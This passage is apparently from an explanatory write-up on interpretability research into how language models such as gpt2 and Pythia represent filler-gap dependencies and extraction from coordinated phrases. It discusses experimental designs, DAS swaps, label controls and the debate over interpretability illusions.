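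The letters can also stand for the average position of each cell along the direction, with higher values nearer the extractable end. The effect of having no object is then

(A + B − C − D) / 2,

and the effect of describing one event is

(A + C − B − D) / 2.

The two effects add up to A − D. If the 16 original phrases follow the pattern their meanings suggest, they fill only cells A and D, so they give the total but not the size of each effect.

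Different accounts of the direction predict different patterns:

| What the direction encodes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first verb has an object | high | high | low | low |
| Whether the verbs describe one event | high | low | high | low |
| How acceptable people find extraction | highest | between | between | lowest |
| The type of word before "and" | high | high | low | low |

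The third row is based on the larger study by Fergus and Goldberg, in which both factors affected people's ratings. The row doesn't specify whether B or C should be higher, so that order would have to come from the new ratings. If the direction tracks acceptability, it should put B and C in the same order as people do.

The first and last rows are identical, so the set needs a few more phrases to separate them. "Took scissors out and cut" has an object, but a particle comes before "and". It should fall low on a direction for objects and high on one for particles. "Drove to the market and bought", from the original 16, tests the opposite case because it has a noun before "and" but no object.

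The easiest experiment would reuse the directions that Boguraev and Mahowald learned and record where the phrases in B and C fall. A stronger test would be to learn a new direction from B and C alone. Li and Kim used a similar strategy to test whether their grammaticality probes merely detected probable sentences. They trained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model.

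For coordination, the researcher would train on C as acceptable and B as unacceptable, then test on A and D. A direction that encodes the presence of an object would now place D above A, because the acceptable training sentences had objects. A direction that encodes events or acceptability would place A above D. This works only if people find extraction from C better than extraction from B. If the missing object matters more to them than the single event, the labels would be wrong.

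### What matching costs

Cell B is the hardest to fill. Readers look for connections between actions, so someone who "fell down and wrote" may seem to be writing about the fall. The researcher would therefore have to ask people whether each phrase describes one event or two, as Fergus and colleagues did, and drop or move any phrase that people read differently than intended.

Many intransitive phrases are also unsuitable because the verb can take an object in another sentence. For example, "slimmed down and wrote" is a poor candidate for B because "what she slimmed down" could refer to a report. "What" can then be the object of both verbs, and extraction from both halves at once is acceptable for a different reason.

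Matching phrases on some features can make them differ more on others. "Sat down and wrote" is a common phrase and "slept over and cut" is a strange one, so a direction that encoded familiarity could look like one that encoded events. The researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to each question's corresponding statement, such as "She slept over and cut the cake", and choose phrases so that probability doesn't vary systematically across the conditions. The researcher also needs plausibility ratings for the statements, since an implausible statement will make a bad question whether or not its structure blocks extraction.

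The first verbs still differ between the columns. Most of those in A and C, such as "went" and "took", have less specific meanings than those in B and D, similar to the difference Boguraev and Mahowald noticed between their own groups. At "and", a left-to-right model can distinguish "took scissors" from "sold scissors" only through the first verb. Using "took" in both columns would remove this difference, but the hidden states at "and" would then be identical unless the preceding context differed. The strictest version would therefore combine the two designs by placing each phrase, with or without an object, after both a one-event context and a two-event context.

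Three phrases per cell are enough to show how the design works but far too few for a reliable estimate. The ratings published by Fergus and colleagues are a good source of more, because they include judgements of how many events each of the 46 statements describes. One statement, "The team won a prize and ate pizza to celebrate", has an object after the first verb but may well describe a single celebration. Boguraev and Mahowald left out statements with words after the second object, because a model that processes text from left to right reaches the gap before those words. Removing "to celebrate" would make the statement fit their templates, but the connection between the two actions would be less clear, so people would have to judge it again.

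## What causal interventions settle and what they leave open

Besides sorting phrases along a direction, Boguraev and Mahowald changed gpt2's hidden states in sentences such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", and the model became more likely to end the sentence after "won". Probes alone can't provide this evidence, because a probe may find a direction that has no influence on the output. But the two phrases in each swap differed in both transitivity and extractability, so a successful swap doesn't show which difference mattered.

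### What a swap changes

Suppose "looked down" has a value of 5 along the learned direction and "baked cookies" has a value of −3. The DAS update moves the second state by 8. This swap has removed the object if the direction encodes whether the first verb has one, or unblocked extraction if it encodes extractability. The arithmetic and the predicted result, a more probable full stop, are the same in either case.

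Under one standard definition, given in *Parasite Features* (2026), a network implements an algorithm only if it has a set of neurons for which every swap, between any source and any base, gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Testing only some pairs may therefore not distinguish between two algorithms. For example, one algorithm might block extraction when the first verb has an object, and another when the verbs describe two separate events. The two probably predict the same output for all 64 pairings of an acceptable phrase with an unacceptable one, but they differ for pairs such as "took an axe and whacked" and "baked cookies and won", which the experiment didn't include.

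A successful swap normally supports only the claim that the model uses something in the subspace that differs between the source and base inputs. Even this claim needs controls, because distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses a direction by its effect on the output.

### Measuring the effect

Arora and colleagues measure a swap by how far it shifts the odds between two possible next words. Let y_b be the word that fits the base sentence and y_s the word that fits the source. With p for the model's probabilities on the base sentence before the swap and p* for those after it, the score is

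log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) ].

Take "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senators" as the source, with invented probabilities:

- Before the swap, "is" has a probability of 0.20 and "are" has 0.02, a ratio of 10.
- After the swap, "is" has 0.05 and "are" has 0.10, a ratio of 2 in favour of "are".
- The score is log(10 × 2), which is about 3.0 with natural logarithms.

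A swap with no effect scores zero. If the swap had instead left "is" at 0.10 and "are" at 0.05, the score would be log(10 × 0.5), or 1.6, although "is" would still be more probable. A positive score therefore means that the prediction moved towards the source, but it may not have reversed. The score also depends only on these two words, so it would still be 3.0 if the swap had reduced "are" to 0.001 and "is" to 0.0005, leaving almost all the probability on other words.

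Boguraev and Mahowald report that gpt2's direction at "and", on which the proposal about two kinds of "and" is based, scored 5.03 higher on average than a control. If the score uses natural logarithms, the real swap multiplied the odds of a full stop rather than "the" by about 150 times as much as the control did.

### Arbitrary and reversed labels

The control is necessary because DAS can produce effects that have little to do with the model's normal behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on 29 linguistic tasks by keeping the two classes of sentence and replacing the words the model had to predict. In a task about gender, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No grammatical mechanism links these words to the sentences, so any effect comes from the method's ability to force an output. As with probes, selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control.

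The table compares DAS with ordinary linear probes, whose directions they used in the same kind of swap.

| Model | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Probe score | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| pythia-410m | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| pythia-6.9b | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the larger effects, but the probe is more selective in the bigger models. Selectivity is the largest difference at any word position between a method's effect on the real task and its effect on arbitrary words, averaged over layers and tasks. DAS's effect on the arbitrary words must therefore have averaged at least 7.5 at the positions where it worked best in pythia-6.9b. DAS even found an effect in pythia-1b before the model was trained.

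As a related control, Boguraev and Mahowald trained a second direction on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped, so that swapping in an acceptable phrase should make "the" more likely instead of the full stop. DAS can't solve this task by reversing the original direction, because a and −a give exactly the same update, so it has to find a different one. If the new direction worked as well as the one trained on the real labels, we would learn little about gpt2 from the original effect.

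The margin of 5.03 is good evidence against that possibility, but not against transitivity. Suppose gpt2 has learned from its training text that "what" rarely belongs to a second verb when the first verb has its own object, and that it uses this regularity. A direction for objects would then work well with the real labels, because the model already connects a missing object with a later gap, and badly with the flipped ones. The control can rule out an effect that DAS created by itself, but a real feature will pass even if it isn't the one the researcher had in mind.

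### Directions that work only during a swap

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input unchanged. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, and the first value has no effect.

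For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet in normal runs the second value is always 0, and the first never affects the output. The swap works because it uses the difference between the inputs in the first value to change the second, which does affect the output when it isn't 0.

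This would be a serious problem for the coordinated phrases. The part of the direction that supplies the difference only has to separate the two groups, and any difference in their words could do that. The word "cookies" could separate them even if objects had no effect on how gpt2 continues the sentence. The swap would then not show that the model uses transitivity, let alone extractability.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the salt to". The model should continue with "Anna", and it uses information about which name came first to do so. They applied DAS to the hidden units of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Swapping activations along the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct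 name by 46.7%, whereas swapping all the MLP's hidden units at once increased it by 8%.

The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect the rest of the model. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions shrank the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name from 46.7% to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model switched to the wrong name. Swapping the whole hidden state had a similar effect (123.6%).

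Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as an ordinary part of how networks distribute information. They also object that the removal test fails a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, a swap along the third value alone, (0, 0, 1), correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. When they remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the swap changes the output to only 1.8.

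That result depends on the length of the direction. The removal shortens it to about 0.45, but a swap along a direction assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the direction brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss worse. The test still fails in the small network, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling. The network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it, and both directions reduce to that one. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in an MLP with 768 outputs.

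They object to the GPT-2 result because the MLP swap made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They read this as a failure to find any structure. They also show that a percentage reduction can sound large when the probability has barely changed, since a fall from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, replying that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so three with an effect like this one would reverse it. The comparison with the full MLP swap seems to be stronger evidence than either argument. If the MLP carried this information in normal runs, replacing all its values should have weakened the preference at least a little.

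For the coordination study, the dispute means that swaps in the residual stream are safer, because every earlier result at a given token passes through it. The direction at "and" comes from there. The directions that Boguraev and Mahowald learned in MLPs need more checking, and a full swap at the same place would be a simple first check.

In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. The coordination study used many more sentences, but every source was acceptable, so the target was always a full stop. An algorithm that always predicts a full stop would fit all the training pairs. Two further swaps would test for this. If the direction tracks acceptability, swapping from an unacceptable phrase into an acceptable one should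 make the full stop less likely, and swapping between two unacceptable phrases should change little.

How much a successful swap shows depends on the kind of subspace the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a method that can apply any nonlinear transformation to the hidden space before the swap can match any model perfectly to any algorithm. In experiments, more than 80% of swaps gave the predicted output even in models with random weights. The general proof doesn't cover methods restricted to linear maps, such as DAS. Those methods still need label controls, because the effect that Arora and colleagues found in an untrained model came from a single linear direction.

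### Transfer between constructions

Testing a direction on new sentences helps only if some of them separate the target property from the confound. The held-out coordinated phrases don't, so a direction for objects would pass the test. Sentences with a different grammatical construction are more likely to separate the two.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* tested transfer between seven constructions:

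- embedded questions after verbs like "know" ("I know who the man liked")
- embedded questions after verbs like "wonder" ("I wonder who the man liked")
- direct questions ("Who did the man like?")
- relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked")
- clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked")
- pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was")
- topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked")

In one set-up, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald trained DAS on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. The words that signal a filler differ across constructions. In embedded questions after "know", the contrast is between "who" and "that", but in clefts it is between "the boy" and "clear", as in "It was clear that the man liked him". There is no obvious reason why a direction that only distinguished "who" from "that" would work on clefts.

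The directions transferred to constructions left out of training. In single-clause sentences, their effect on these constructions was significantly larger than on either of two controls at every word position. One control was subject-verb agreement ("The boy that the man liked is"), which also links distant words but has no gap. The other contrasted transitive and intransitive verbs, as in "liked him" and "ran". It had the same possible next words as the embedded questions, a pronoun or a full stop, so it could show whether the direction merely encoded that an object was still expected.

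The transitivity control is informative only at the verb. Before the verb, its sentences differ in ways that don't matter, such as "last night" and "yesterday", so there is nothing to transfer. Even at the verb, transfer was stronger between the filler-gap constructions than in the control.

This doesn't rule out a confound in the coordination study, which trained a different direction, but researchers could apply the same control there. They could take the direction learned at the first verb of the coordinated phrases and, in these simple sentences, replace the value along it at "liked" with the value from "ran". If the full stop became more likely and "him" less likely, the direction would carry information about transitivity.

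Transfer was also stronger when both sentences had a filler of the same type, either a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), even within a single construction. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald compare this effect to human speakers' tendency to reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words repeat. The directions evidently encode information about the filler as well as its presence, so "filler-gap dependency" only approximately describes what they encode.

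The same pattern appears in a much smaller experiment. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words chosen to resemble a child's input. On direct questions, a direction learned from other direct questions scored 10.56, and one learned from topicalization scored 7.82. On topicalization, a direction learned from topicalization scored 9.79, and one learned from direct questions scored 6.21. Learning the direction from the other construction therefore preserved 74% of the effect on direct questions and 63% on topicalization. Part of the loss may come from punctuation, which Desai and Nair mention as a possible confound, because the questions end in a question mark and the topicalized sentences in a full stop.

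Boguraev and Mahowald applied the transfer method to coordination, using directions learned from simple sentences such as "I saw what she got". The training data included none of the 16 phrases, so the directions can't have been fitted to the difference in transitivity between them. Swaps along these directions had larger effects on phrases with higher wh-licensing scores. Boguraev and Mahowald take this as evidence that the ordinary filler-gap mechanism operates in coordination but can be blocked.

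Part of this correlation follows from how the two scores are calculated. The wh-licensing score combines four log probabilities: the full stop and "the", each after "what" and after "that". If a swap fully changed the model's prediction after "that" to its prediction after "what", the odds score would combine the same four numbers in the same way, so the two scores would be equal. A phrase with a licensing score near zero therefore leaves almost nothing for a swap to transfer, whatever the cause of the low score. The correlation does suggest that the direction carries a similar share of the difference in most phrases, which supports the idea of shared machinery, but it doesn't show what blocks that machinery.

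### New words and a control about capitals

A learned direction may also depend on the particular words in its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, note that the 2025 study used some of the same output words in training and testing, even when the type of filler changed. They rebuilt the seven constructions from a vocabulary of 4,275 words, with several fillers and several possible output words. They also made a second test set with entirely different vocabulary and new sentence templates.

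In Pythia 1B, the DAS directions failed to generalize to the second set. That set changed both the templates and the words, so vocabulary alone may not explain the failure. Activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output and involves no training, still gave a consistent pattern on both sets. The coordination study held out some phrases but reused the same templates, so its directions haven't passed a test this strict.

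Kumon and Yanaka also included a control about capital cities. "Paris is the capital of" should continue with "France", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". As in the filler-gap sentences, a word near the start determines the prediction several words later. Three attention heads in the middle layers mattered in all the filler-gap constructions, while the capital-city sentences showed a different pattern. Carrying information from an early word to a later one therefore doesn't always produce the pattern shared by the filler-gap constructions.

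To check what these heads do, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 and ran the BLiMP grammar benchmark. Scores on filler-gap sentences mostly rose or stayed the same. Scores also rose in other categories, including the reference of words like "herself" and agreement across an intervening phrase. The researchers suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies in general. The experiment that identified the heads contrasted only fillers, so it couldn't have revealed a wider role.

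Activation patching doesn't remove confounds either, because replacing a whole component carries over every difference between the source and the base. Patching from "looked down" into "baked cookies", for example, would transfer transitivity along with all the other differences.

### Checking a graded result

Boguraev and Mahowald also found that phrases fall along their directions roughly in order of extractability. A partial correlation can estimate how much of this relationship remains after accounting for transitivity. With x for a phrase's position, y for its extraction score and z for transitivity (1 for no object, 0 for an object), the formula is

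r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that position correlates at 0.80 with the extraction score and at 0.85 with transitivity, and that the extraction score correlates at 0.80 with transitivity. The partial correlation is then (0.80 − 0.85 × 0.80) / √(0.2775 × 0.36) ≈ 0.12 / 0.316 ≈ 0.38, less than half the original 0.80. With 33 phrases, its 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.64.

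In the published scores for the 16 phrases, human ratings correlate at 0.91 with gpt2's wh-licensing scores and at 0.94 with those of both pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b. Controlling for whether the first verb has an object lowers these correlations to 0.07, 0.39 and 0.37 respectively, and none is statistically significant. Ratings vary little among phrases with an object and among those without one, so the low correlations don't show that the models' scores depend only on objects. But nearly all of the agreement between human ratings and model scores in this sample comes from the difference between the two groups.

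Controlling for transitivity can also remove too much. If an object really makes extraction harder, part of what the calculation subtracts belongs to the effect under study. A low partial correlation would then mean only that position adds little to what the object already predicts, and the direction could still be related to extraction. The control can instead remove too little, because a label of 0 or 1 leaves out how strongly a verb predicts an object, and differences in that strength could produce the remaining correlation.

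Another weakness of the correlation over all 33 phrases is that 12 of them in each run were training phrases, and DAS had chosen the direction so that interventions would work between the two groups they came from. Suppose six training phrases have a position and score of 1, and the other six have −1 for both. Suppose also that the remaining 21 phrases average zero on each measure, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the two measures are uncorrelated among them. The overall correlation would still be 0.70, entirely because of the training phrases.

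Using only the 17 phrases that never appeared in training would be better, but with a sample that small, a partial correlation of 0.38 would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.15). More phrases would help, especially ones where transitivity and extractability don't go together.

### Swaps between phrases that match in transitivity

A decisive swap would use a source and a base that differ in extractability but match in transitivity, such as the matched phrases proposed earlier. "Took scissors and cut" and "sold scissors and cut" both have an object, but only the first is easy to read as a single event. If the learned direction encodes whether a phrase has an object, both phrases have the same position along it, so the update is zero and the prediction can't change.

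The table gives the effect on the full stop after "cut", assuming that people's ratings confirm the intended differences. The extractability column also depends on the assumption that both factors matter, as they do for people.

| Source | Base | Direction for objects | Direction for single events | Direction for extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| took scissors and cut | sold scissors and cut | no change | more likely | more likely |
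| leaned over and cut | slept over and cut | no change | more likely | more likely |
| slept over and cut | sold scissors and cut | more likely | no change | more likely |
| leaned over and cut | took scissors and cut | more likely | no change | more likely |

Applying the existing directions to these pairs would show what those directions encode. Training a new direction on the first two kinds of pair would show whether the model has any usable feature for extractability apart from the object. The researcher should first check that the model's wh-licensing scores differ between the source and the base, since otherwise a swap has no difference to transfer. The new direction should also beat a control with flipped labels and work on verbs it was not trained on.

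A test like this failed on arithmetic in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). The study paired four-digit problems that differed in whether a digit carried over into a particular column. Both problems in a pair had the same preceding digit in the answer and the same carry out of that column, so a swap should change only one digit of the answer. Swaps along the learned subspaces produced exactly the right new answer in 1.6% of held-out problems for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Such a failure leaves open whether the information is missing at that position or has a form that the method can't swap.

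Success with the coordinated phrases would be easier to interpret. Both phrases have the same object, so the object couldn't explain why a swap from "took scissors" into "sold scissors" made the model predict that the sentence would end after "cut". Verb frequency still could, because "took" is more common than "sold", so some training pairs should have the more common verb in the unacceptable phrase.
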